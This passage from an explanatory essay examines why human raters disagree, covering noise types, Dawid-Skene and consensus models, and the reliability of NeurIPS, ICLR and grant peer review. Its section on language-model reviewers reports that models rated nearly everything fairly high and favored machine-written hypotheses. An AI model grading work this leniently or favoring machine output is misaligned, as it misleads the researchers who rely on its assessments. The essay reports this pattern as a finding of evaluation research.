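| Agreement between the majorities of two panels of five | 95% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
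| Range across pairs of raters | all near 75% | all near 75% | half at 100%, half at 50% | half at 100%, half at 50% |

Asking the same raters again identifies the two camps only if the alternative is noise or guessing that changes each time. A rater who always fills the gap with the same assumption also has perfect self-agreement, as does a birdwatcher who learned the wrong way to recognize a raven and repeats the mistake every time. High self-agreement therefore shows that a rater has a stable basis for an answer, which could be a defensible standard, an unstated assumption or a mistake.

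Adding raters shows whether disagreement averages out. If the cause is noise, a majority of five raters is right 97.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% for one rater, and two such panels nearly always reach the same answer. With the other two causes, adding raters doesn't produce a majority on the disputed half of the questions. The way raters split is more informative than the presence of dissent, which is only weak evidence against noise in a large pool because about 15% of noisy raters answer each question wrongly however many there are.

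Supplying the missing fact is the only test that can tell whether raters disagree because of fixed habits or because they form two camps. Someone has to know what is missing, and the raters have to be given a fact rather than a rule that dictates the answer. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television shows into categories of violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. Strict definitions produced agreement, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders had agreed on a question that few viewers would recognize as the original one.

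Discussion is the least conclusive test. If the disagreement comes from noise, raters should notice their slips and move toward the right answer. If they lack a fact, they may recognize the gap and either call the question unanswerable or settle on a shared assumption. If they belong to two camps, they should come to understand each other and still disagree. But people may also give in to a confident colleague or agree just to finish, so raters can end up agreeing whatever caused the original disagreement.

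Without tests like these, explanations of disagreement easily become circular. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes how researchers treat varied labels as a sign that a task is subjective, then use its subjectivity to decide how much of the variation is legitimate. One way to avoid this is to measure the causes separately and treat each differently. The workflow in *Judgment Sieve* (2023) scores each item for ambiguity and, separately, for disagreement. The more ambiguous items get extra context, while raters discuss the more disputed ones and write new guidelines.

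### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide noise by its source. Level noise is variation in raters' averages, such as when one teacher marks every essay more harshly than another. Pattern noise is variation in how raters respond to particular items. Two equally harsh teachers may rank the same essays differently because one cares more about style and the other about evidence. Occasion noise is variation within one rater over time, due to mood, fatigue or the previous essay. In the book, occasion noise is the temporary part of pattern noise, and the lasting part is called "stable pattern noise".

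In the earlier example, real differences between essays contribute a variance of 4, differences in harshness contribute 1, and everything else contributes 3. The differences in harshness are level noise. The remaining 3 combines stable pattern noise with occasion noise, and separating the two requires the reviewers to score the same essays again. If all of it is occasion noise, a reviewer's new scores will correlate with their old ones at 4/7, or 0.57, the same as their correlation with a colleague's scores. If all of it is stable pattern noise, the correlation will be 1. If 2 is stable pattern noise and 1 is occasion noise, the correlation will be 6/7, or 0.86.

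Real raters tend to fall between the extremes. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators each judged 60 images a second time. Their new scores had a rank correlation of 0.788 with their old ones, significantly higher than the correlation between different annotators. Some of the variation between annotators was therefore stable, and some was occasion noise, which would appear even if two annotators were identical.

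Repeat tests can also mislead. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that two annotators scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. None of the cases in the table would produce this pattern. The likely explanation is that the texts were grouped by how much the annotators' first scores had differed (under 3 points, about 25, or more than 50). When first scores differ widely, at least one tends to be unusually far off, so first scores on those texts are poor predictors of the same person's later scores.

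The book's categories locate variation without establishing whether it is error. Kahneman and his co-authors had in mind organizations such as insurers and courts, where a customer's or defendant's outcome should not depend on which employee or judge handles the case. For such organizations, all three kinds of noise are unwanted. But if raters split into two camps, each with a defensible standard, their disagreement would also count as stable pattern noise, or as level noise if one camp said yes more often than the other. Occasion noise is easier to classify, since raters who contradict themselves on the same evidence cannot have followed one fixed standard both times.

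### Inferring the hidden answers

Often researchers have only one set of answers and cannot go back to the raters. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each rater's errors from such data. Their example was the patient record, in which doctors may enter different answers and nobody knows the true one. The model assumes that every item has a true answer, hidden from the researcher, and that every rater has a characteristic pattern of errors. It finds both by going back and forth between them:

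1. Give each item a provisional answer, usually based on the share of raters who chose each option.
2. Treat these answers as true. Count how common each one is, and how often each rater gives each response when the true answer is yes and when it is no.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, so that more accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

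Suppose the procedure currently estimates that yes and no are equally common, that rater A is right 90% of the time, and that raters B and C are each right 60% of the time. On one item, A says yes and the others say no. If the true answer is yes, the probability of these responses is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of yes is then 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although two of the three raters said no. Because the model has separate error rates for each true answer, it can also allow for a doctor who rarely misses a disease but often raises false alarms.

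All this assumes that each item has exactly one true answer. Among items with the same true answer, the raters' errors must be independent, and each rater must be equally likely to err on every item, so no item can be harder than another. Raters must also do better than chance overall, because swapping every yes and no in the hidden answers would fit the data equally well.

With noisy raters like those above, the assumptions hold and the method works. When a fact is missing, the model still selects an answer and can assign it a very high probability. If the model's estimate of accuracy is 75% for each of 20 raters and they split 11 to 9, it gives the majority answer a probability of 90%, even if all 20 were guessing at random.

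With many raters split between the two camps, the best fit of Dawid and Skene's model treats one camp as always right and the other as guessing. The reverse fits equally well, so which camp the model treats as right depends on where the calculation starts. The model assumes that there is a true answer, so its output is not evidence that one exists.

### Testing for a shared answer key

An ethnographer who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious faces a similar problem, because she knows neither the locally accepted answers nor which villagers know them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed the cultural consensus model, which estimates both at once. As in Dawid and Skene's model, people who agree more with others count as more knowledgeable, and their answers carry more weight. However, researchers who use the cultural consensus model first check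 whether a single answer key fits the data.

For true/false questions, let D be a person's competence, meaning the share of questions to which they know the accepted answer, and suppose that they guess the rest evenly. If everyone draws on the same key, the earlier formula for raters with independent errors applies, with D in place of 2p − 1:

2A − 1 = D₁ × D₂

If raters share an answer key, one number per rater should be enough to reproduce the agreement between every pair. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for the fewest underlying patterns that account for the correlations between raters. A common rule of thumb is to accept a shared key if the strongest pattern is at least three times as large as the next.

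The two camps clearly fail this test. Two people from the same camp always agree, so 2A − 1 is 1, and both must have a competence of 1. Everyone in the pool must therefore have a competence of 1, so people from different camps should always agree too. But they agree on half the questions, which makes 2A − 1 equal to 0. Factor analysis would find two patterns of equal size.

Noisy raters pass the test because 2A − 1 is 0.5 for every pair, which fits a competence of 0.71 for each person. Raters who each make a fresh guess at a missing fact pass with the same numbers, even though nobody could know the answers to half the questions. The test can detect only lasting groups, so it also misses camps whose members change from question to question.

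When its conditions hold, cultural consensus analysis needs few people. *Culture as Consensus* reports good results from as few as four informants in familiar cultural domains. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares the method to reconstructing a test's lost answer key from the answers of those who know most, and stresses that agreement amounts to knowledge only under specific conditions.

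Even then, the recovered key records what the community believes. If everyone in a village has learned that a certain plant cures fever, the model will recover a single key and estimate high competence whether or not the plant works. The same is true of Hanson's priests. An anthropologist wants to measure the shared belief, but finding out how to treat a fever requires a clinical trial.

### Errors and variation in one dataset

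Few datasets let researchers look for several causes of disagreement at once. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes one such dataset, VariErr. Four annotators did a common language task, deciding whether a premise makes a second statement true, makes it false or does neither. They labelled 500 items, could give an item more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later (two months, according to a later analysis of the data), they judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written it.

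In one item, the premise is that the price of a newspaper insert "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and annotators had to judge the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two annotators said the premise doesn't settle it, because it gives no maximum. One said the statement was true and another said it was false, and both later rejected their own reasons. Two colleagues accepted the reason given for "false", "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", after its author had rejected it.

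Annotators failed to reaffirm 11% of their own reasons, and 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that nobody who had given it still supported. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers dropped the reasons that annotators had not reaffirmed, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50 with the first filter and to 1.28 with the second. Some of the original disagreement was therefore error by the annotators' own standards, and some remained after they reviewed their reasons.

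The size of each part is less certain. The annotators saw everyone's reasons before judging their own, so they might have rejected one because they had made a mistake, because a colleague had a better argument, or because they deferred to the colleague. Dropping labels that most colleagues reject is also bound to raise agreement, even if the minority had a defensible reading. And the 500 items came from a collection of sentences on which earlier annotators had already disagreed, so we cannot use them to estimate how common either kind of disagreement is in ordinary data.

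In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used VariErr to ask whether its annotators were aiming at one truth or each had their own. Their framework divides the sources of error into the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and passing circumstances, and adds a term for stable differences in how a particular annotator reads a particular item. The last three correspond roughly to level, occasion and stable pattern noise, except that the framework allows the stable differences in reading to be legitimate.

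For their main diagnostic, Chew and colleagues modelled the chance that one annotator would accept another's reason. They estimated how much that chance varied with the item, the writer of the reason, the checker, and the pairing of writer and checker. If the item matters most, the annotators probably share one standard and find some items harder than others. If the people and pairings matter most, the annotators may have different standards.

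| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 |
| Who wrote the reason | 0.02 |
| Who checked the reason | 1.16 |
| Pairing of writer and checker | 0.23 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better. They cite the differences between checkers and between pairings, the latter suggesting that some annotators consistently found each other's reasoning more convincing. But in their ideal profile for individual truths, the variances for writers and pairings should far exceed the item variance. In this data, those two variances add up to 0.25, about a quarter of the item variance.

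The largest figure, for checkers, may simply reflect that some annotators were more willing than others to say that a reason made sense, which would be level noise. That figure is also very imprecise because there were only four annotators. The 16 pairings include the four in which people checked their own reasons, so some of the pairing effect could come from people favoring their own work. Overall, there is clear evidence that items differ and that checkers differ in strictness, but weaker evidence of lasting camps.

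Two other models in the paper define error differently and give opposite results. When an error means departing from the group's preferred label, items vary far more (0.55) than annotators do (0.09). When it means later rejecting one's own reason, annotators vary greatly (1.41) and items hardly at all. The second result may reflect people's willingness to admit a mistake more than differences in what they hold to be true. The first model also includes a small variance (0.05) for occasion noise, the effect of passing circumstances, but this figure comes from applying two definitions of error to the same answers. VariErr never repeats the exact labelling task, so it cannot measure occasion noise directly.

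Chew and colleagues also compared ambiguous items, on which annotators had accepted more than one label, with the rest. On the ambiguous items, the odds that annotators departed from the group's label were nine times as high, but the odds that they rejected their own reasons were about a third lower. This looks like the pattern that plural answers would produce, with people disagreeing and standing by what they said. But part of the pattern follows from the definition, because an item counts as ambiguous only if someone still accepts each of the competing labels.

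The paper acknowledges limits on what its diagnostic can establish. Two annotators may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and a group of experts may disagree consistently with a group of novices who are wrong. High item variance also cannot show whether an item is hard or incomplete, since both would make everyone's answers less predictable. Telling the two apart still requires someone who can supply the missing information.

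### Disputes that discussion can settle

Mike Schaekermann, a computer scientist then at the University of Waterloo, studied the remaining test in a series of experiments on which disagreements people can resolve by talking. For the first, *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. In one, workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. In the other, they judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. This second task had written rules, and 25 of its 40 sentences had a known answer. Workers answered alone, then discussed disputed cases anonymously in groups of two or three. Each then gave a private verdict, with the option of calling the case irresolvable.

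Before the discussion, 49% of workers on the place task expected missing context to cause disagreement, compared with 4% on the sarcasm task. For contradictory evidence, the figures were 18% and 43%. Groups were less likely to agree if their members blamed personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence, but not if they blamed missing context. When groups settled a dispute that had a known answer, those that had blamed missing context were more likely to choose the right answer.

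That fits the idea that missing facts are easier to deal with than differences in taste, but nobody in these groups received those facts. The rules for the place task barred workers from inferring anything the sentence left out. Workers could therefore settle a dispute by reminding each other of that rule, under which even an incomplete sentence had a definite answer.

Other results fit the simple predictions less well. Sarcasm was the more subjective task and caused more initial disagreement, but disputes about it were at least as likely to end in agreement as disputes about places. So whether a group could agree was a poor guide to whether the question had one right answer.

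Discussion did improve accuracy on the place task. Workers who only reconsidered their answers, or who saw that others disagreed but couldn't talk to them, showed no detectable improvement, although these comparison groups had only 24 and 26 members. To check for conformity, the researchers looked at groups that began with two people against one. About half ended with the original majority's answer. The rest included disputes that were never settled, so the result doesn't show how often the lone dissenter won or gave in. Workers also had a reason to converge, because the promised bonus for a disputed case depended on the whole group giving the correct answer.

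*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) examined disagreement among experts in sleep staging. In this task, technologists divide a night's recording of brain waves and other signals into 30-second windows and assign each window to one of five stages. The 36 experts worked in 12 panels of three, and each panel scored one patient's night. All three members gave the same answer for 56% of the 10,349 windows.

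The panels then reviewed the 4,543 disputed windows in writing. The experts took turns, under pseudonyms, reading the others' latest answers and arguments and choosing a stage again. For each choice, they had to cite a rule from the scoring guidelines and indicate how far the recording met its conditions. Three rounds of this structured discussion raised full agreement from 56% to 84% of all windows and left 1,667 of the original disputes (37%) unresolved.

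Some of the initial disagreement arose because the experts viewed the signals at different scales. The software let them change the display scale, and panels whose members had used different scales disagreed more often at first. These differences had no detectable effect on whether a disagreement lasted, as one would expect if people can correct for them once they discuss what they saw. Differences in experience predicted both the initial disagreement and its persistence.

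The strongest predictor of a lasting dispute was disagreement over whether a particular feature was present, above all the slow brain waves that mark deep sleep. This suggests that many of the remaining disputes were about how to apply a guideline to an unclear signal. The link is partly a result of the method, though, because experts who still chose different sleep stages would normally have to cite different rules, and therefore different features.

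Earlier face-to-face discussions had a very different outcome. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists score 1,920 windows separately. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the windows and met to discuss 30 of those. They could declare any case irresolvable, but they reached unanimous decisions on all 30.

Some of these disputes ended for reasons that had little to do with persuasion. Three ended once the experts had agreed on the stage of a nearby window, because the signs of a new stage sometimes appear only at the moment of transition. In three cases, including one of these, the answer depended on whether an expert had already reviewed the whole recording and learned what was normal for that patient. A second look at the rest of the night supplied the missing information. Other windows contained two stages, and the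 experts had to decide which was dominant. The researchers suggest that parts of the brain can take minutes to change state, in which case assigning a 30-second window a single stage creates some of the ambiguity.

The two sleep studies used different experts and cases, so their settlement rates, 100% and 63% of disputes, are not directly comparable. But there is some reason to suspect that experts conformed in the face-to-face setting. When Schaekermann and his colleagues tried in-person sessions while designing the 2019 study, they saw the most dominant or seemingly most expert participants sway the discussions, so they later hid everyone's identity.

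On the 30 cases discussed in person, two technologists' original answers matched the final decisions with kappas of 0.63 and 0.50. The third technologist's kappa was 0.02, although on the full set of 1,920 windows this person had agreed with the majority about as well as the other two. The group did not always adopt the original majority answer, since its final decisions matched a simple majority vote with a kappa of only 0.54. The third technologist may have recognized a string of errors or may have given way to the others, and the unanimous decisions are consistent with both explanations.

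## Rater noise, as measured in peer review

In a group discussion, it is hard to tell persuasion from deference. Peer review allows a cleaner test, because a conference can send the same paper to two committees that work independently. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has done this twice with real submissions.

### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 the conference's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random for review by two committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, and assigned the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand so that each committee had the expertise it needed. Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the results for the 166 papers that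 completed the process.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers (74%) and disagreed on 43 (26%). The first accepted 25.9% of the papers and the second 26.5%, so chance agreement is 0.259 × 0.265 + 0.741 × 0.735 = 0.613. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613)/(1 − 0.613) = 0.33.

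Cortes's guess was almost exactly right, but the result still surprised many researchers because of what it meant for the accepted papers. The second committee accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that the first accepted, so a different committee would have changed about half the program. The two committees still agreed on 74% of papers because 101 of their 123 agreements were rejections. Each committee rejected about three papers in four, so if they had chosen at random, they would have shared only about a quarter of their acceptances. The figure of one half is rough because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range for the share of acceptances in common at 38% to 64%.

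By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, to 9,122, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 882 papers, in which the reviewers did not know that any paper had a second committee. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, and a different committee would again have changed about half the accepted list.

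The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, so the committees could not disagree on those. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers and kappa is 0.31. Counting the withdrawn papers as agreed rejections raises kappa to 0.35. Neither kappa suggests much change since 2014.

The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One chose 29 for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. In 24 cases, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

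### How much of a score belongs to the paper

Cortes and Lawrence also used the 2014 scores to estimate where the variation came from. Their model divides each score into a part shared by everyone who reviewed the paper (variance 1.28), a part for the reviewer's general harshness (0.24), and a remainder (1.27). Harshness is level noise, and the remainder mixes stable pattern noise with occasion noise. After the organizers corrected for harshness, the paper accounted for 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, of the variance, and Cortes and Lawrence call the other half subjective.

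The comparison between committees suggests that the paper's share is smaller. The committees' average scores for the same paper correlated at 0.55, which Cortes and Lawrence treat as consistent with their 50%. But 0.50 is the correlation their model implies between two individual reviewers, and averages should agree better than individuals do. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n raters when one rater has reliability r:

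nr/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.50 and three reviewers on each side, the committees' averages should have correlated at 0.75. The actual correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer. The model probably overestimates the paper's share because reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper, and the model attributes any resulting agreement to the paper itself. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) applies the same formula to the 2021 experiment and gets 0.26 if committees typically had four reviewers, or 0.32 if they had three.

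Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether its review scores had predicted citations. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced to where they eventually appeared, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

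That may be too harsh on the reviewers. Citations measure influence, which is only part of what reviewers assess. Accepted papers also tend to have high scores, and this narrow range weakens the correlation between scores and citations. Still, citations are the best available record of which papers deserved a place, and Cortes and Lawrence warn against using consistency as a substitute. Two committees that both accepted the papers with the longest reference lists would choose badly despite agreeing perfectly.

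### Journals, and the value of more reviewers

The NeurIPS figures are typical of peer review. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean ICC of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. These averages come largely from different sets of studies, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the reviewers.

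Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, measured agreement in another way, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers from the same conference was better 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, 61% corresponds to a correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers' scores. These quite different data therefore suggest that about a third of the variance in one reviewer's scores comes from differences between the papers.

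The true average for journals may be lower. Bornmann and colleagues found lower reliability in larger studies, and they suspect that small studies are published mainly when they show high agreement. When the researchers gave large studies more weight, the mean ICC fell to 0.23.

A single reviewer's rating is unreliable, but journals and conferences rarely rely on just one. With an ICC of 0.34, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 3 × 0.34/(1 + 2 × 0.34) = 0.61 for the average of three reviewers. Each further reviewer adds less. It takes eight reviewers to reach 0.80 and 18 to reach 0.90, and few journals could recruit that many.

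This improvement does not show that the disagreement was error. The formula holds for any differences between reviewers drawn at random from the same pool, including differences of taste. If half the reviewers in a field love bold papers and half distrust them, two large panels will give a bold paper nearly the same middling average.

Bornmann and colleagues also found that discipline had no effect on agreement, although reviewers are commonly believed to agree more in the natural sciences, where researchers share more theory. Only seven of the 44 coefficients in that analysis came from the natural sciences, so it could have missed a moderate difference. But the result makes sense if reviewers disagree mostly about what is worth publishing. Two physicists can both verify a calculation and still disagree about whether it is important. Bornmann and colleagues favor the sociologist Stephen Cole's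 explanation that consensus is weak at the research frontier of every discipline.

### A reliability of zero

The lowest figure in this literature comes from grant review. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had reviewers score 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded. From 83 ratings they estimated a reliability of zero, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.14, and concluded that there was no agreement among the reviewers. They said they could not tell whether this held for all applications, but other researchers later cited the study as support for the view that peer review is completely arbitrary.

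Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that the choice of proposals could have produced this result. Reliability falls when the items are alike, even if the reviewers are no worse, an effect that statisticians call restricted range. The estimates that Erosheva and colleagues collected from earlier research fit the idea:

| Agency | Proposals | Which ones | Reliability of one reviewer |
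|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | all | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 260 | all | 0.14 to 0.41 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | all | 0.26 |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | best 78% | 0.15 to 0.17 |
| NIH (two studies by Pier and colleagues) | 25 | funded only | 0.00 and 0.08 |

If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, removing just the weakest 22% cuts its variance by nearly half. That would lower the Austrian figure from 0.26 to about 0.17, close to the Australian one.

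Erosheva and colleagues then analyzed two sets of scores that covered every submission, good and bad. One came from the NIH, with 2,076 applications, and the other from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, with 72 applications and three reviewers for each. Both sets had overall reliabilities above 0.6. In the Institute's set, the reliability of one reviewer was 0.37, which gives 0.64 for the average of three by the Spearman–Brown formula.

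Selecting only the best proposals lowers reliability even if the reviewers stay the same. If real differences between proposals contribute a variance of 37 and everything else contributes 63, reliability is 0.37. Among the best fifth of the proposals, the variance in quality is only about 22% as large, or 8, so reliability falls to 8/(8 + 63) = 0.11.

In a small sample, the estimate of a low reliability can be exactly zero. Chance alone makes the proposals' average scores differ somewhat, and the usual method attributes only the variation beyond that to quality. If the averages differ by less than chance would predict, the estimate is zero. In a shorter paper, *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, the same three researchers ranked the 72 applications by average score and recalculated reliability for the top two, the top three and so on. Several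 of the estimates for the top applications were zero.

This demonstration somewhat overstates the effect, because it selects proposals by the same scores it then analyzes. Proposals with lucky scores end up at the top, and their average scores are closer together than their quality is. In Pier's study, by contrast, new reviewers scored proposals that had won funding in an earlier review.

An earlier review also cannot identify the true best fifth of proposals. If it used three reviewers like those above, the fifth it chose would still have about half the original variance in quality, and the reliability of one new reviewer would be about 0.23, which is above the top of Pier's interval. Restricted range therefore probably explains much of Pier's estimate of zero, but perhaps not all of it. The funded proposals may have been unusually alike, since applicants had revised some of them after a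 first attempt, or Pier's reviewers may have been noisier than those above.

Some funders support fewer than 10% of applications, so they need reviewers to tell excellent proposals from very good ones. It is still unclear whether reviewers can. Erosheva and colleagues say that existing scores can't settle this, because reviewers gave them on a scale meant for all submissions. To find out, someone would have to ask reviewers to compare only the best proposals.

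### Has the signal in ICLR scores weakened?

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so researchers can track reviewer agreement from year to year. Huang analyzed the final scores of about 36,000 papers from 2017 to 2025. The share of score variance due to differences between papers ranged from 38% in 2021 to 58% in 2017, and was 43% in 2025. Huang found no robust trend in how often a second committee would reverse a decision.

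*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) instead examines the scores reviewers gave before they had read each other's reviews or the authors' replies. The results are less reassuring. The last column below comes from simulations in which the conference accepts the top 32% of papers by first-round score alone.

| Conference year | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviews of a paper | Share of accepted list that fresh reviewers would accept again |
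|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 54% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 54% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47% |

From 2023 to 2025, while the rating scale and review form stayed the same, the share of variance in review scores that came from differences between papers fell from 24% to 19%. The scores don't support blaming careless, overworked reviewers, because the variance among reviews of the same paper also fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell much more, from 0.73 to 0.49. If it had stayed at its 2023 level, the papers' share would have risen to 26%.

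So the main change was that the papers' scores were less spread out, another case of restricted range. Clear recommendations to accept fell from 12.0% of ratings to 7.8%, and more papers scored near the acceptance threshold. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether outstanding papers had become a smaller share of submissions or reviewers had become reluctant to give high scores.

The last column falls more sharply in 2027 mainly because reviewers had four possible ratings instead of six, and each paper had about three reviews, down from about four, when the researchers collected the scores. In the simulations, these changes lowered the figure far more than the small further rise in noise did.

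The two analyses are more consistent than they seem, because Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores. The difference arises because reviewers change their scores during discussion. In 2025, among papers that authors had not withdrawn, the correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 afterward. Reviewers raised 30% of their ratings and lowered only 1.5%, and those who had first given lower scores than their colleagues were especially likely to raise them.

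The extra agreement may have come from authors' replies that corrected real misunderstandings. To test how much could appear without such corrections, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who changed their scores in the same pattern but learned nothing new about the papers. In the 2025 simulation, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% by quality, defined as the opinion a paper's reviewers share, fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Conformity could therefore have produced most of the extra agreement, but the simulation doesn't establish that it did.

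NeurIPS 2021 provides a more direct test of whether discussion reveals something about the paper. If it does, the scores of two separate committees should also move closer together. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

Huang's share of 38% to 58% therefore probably overstates what independent reviewers have in common. Huang checked the method against NeurIPS 2021. With four reviewers per committee, it predicted splits on 21.9% of papers that reached a decision, but the actual figure was 26.6%. Discussion may explain the gap, although Huang notes that inconsistency in the area chairs' final decisions could too.

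### Consistent machines

Language models can apply the same standard to thousands of papers without tiring. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the consistency of four models, since superseded, with that of the NeurIPS committees. A model reviewed each paper against a detailed list of criteria, then picked the better paper in each of up to 20,000 pairs. The researchers used these choices to rank the papers and counted the top quarter as accepted. They did this twice with each model and compared the lists of accepted papers, both within and between models.

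Many pairs of lists differed on fewer papers than the human committees had. Models from the same developer agreed most, but some pairs from different developers agreed less than two committees choosing at random would.

Part of this advantage comes from the procedure. If the models ranked only the roughly 2,700 test papers, each paper would appear in about 15 of the 20,000 comparisons, and by the Spearman–Brown logic people would also look more consistent if conferences could average that many opinions. Running one model twice measures whether it agrees with itself, which is an easier standard than agreement between strangers. Models from one developer may also share errors. The poor agreement between models from different developers suggests that at least some of them had stable standards of their own rather than a shared grasp of quality.

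Zhao and colleagues do have evidence that the models' scores are meaningful. The models' rankings tracked the conferences' real decisions, and the criteria, which a search had selected to predict citations, did so much better than human reviewers' scores. The models are therefore useful for forecasting citations. These results don't prove that the models can recognize a correct or important paper, because a model that gave high scores to papers on fashionable topics could do well on both tests.

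In a survey by Bao and colleagues, more than 5,000 scientists rated research hypotheses that models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and several models rated the same hypotheses. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35. Two human reviewers' ratings of the same paper correlate at about the same level, so this result alone doesn't show that models are worse raters than people. But the models gave nearly everything a fairly high score, and they rated machine-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Bao and colleagues warn that when one model approves another's work, the agreement may come from similar training.

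### Reviewers who are meant to differ

Editors often pick reviewers because they will notice different things, so some disagreement may not be "noise" in the sense of reviewers aiming at the same answer and missing. Bornmann and colleagues quote two researchers who regard low agreement as a possible strength. Bailar thinks that too much agreement is a sign that some reviewers are redundant. Langfeldt argues that a panel whose members disagree may be highly competent, because it represents a wide range of views about good research.

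This argument covers two situations. Reviewers may have different information, like the analysts who each saw only part of a company's profits. For example, a statistician might find a flaw in a drug trial's analysis, while a physician knows that hospitals have stopped using the drug. Or reviewers may see everything and still disagree, because one values a bold idea with thin evidence and another prefers a small, solid advance.

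Even when reviewers differ for legitimate reasons, the outcome is just as much a matter of luck for the author. The blog post *peer review agreement* quotes Lee, who says that when reviewers differ, the result can depend arbitrarily on whose perspectives are "brought to bear". The post concludes that journals and funders should let reviewers discuss their differences before anyone turns them into numbers and averages them. The evidence from NeurIPS and ICLR suggests that such discussions may lead reviewers on the same panel to agree without making a second panel any more likely to agree with the first.

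Several findings suggest that disagreement between reviewers is noise rather than a difference in viewpoint. After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and their seniors about papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of answers, they said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. Some splits arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Differences in how harshly reviewers score papers are also hard to defend as differences in viewpoint.

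In the 2023 ICLR scores, pairs of reviews correlated at about 0.27 when both reviewers were confident and about 0.20 when both were less confident. We would expect this difference if part of the disagreement came from reviewers who were unsure of their judgments.

Other findings point to real differences of opinion. In 45% of the answers to the same survey, chairs stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did they say that the other committee had been right. People get attached to their decisions, and the chairs who replied may have been the most diligent, so the 45% is weak evidence on its own. But NeurIPS also asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, and they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Co-authors have read their papers closely, so hurried reading can't explain their disagreement.

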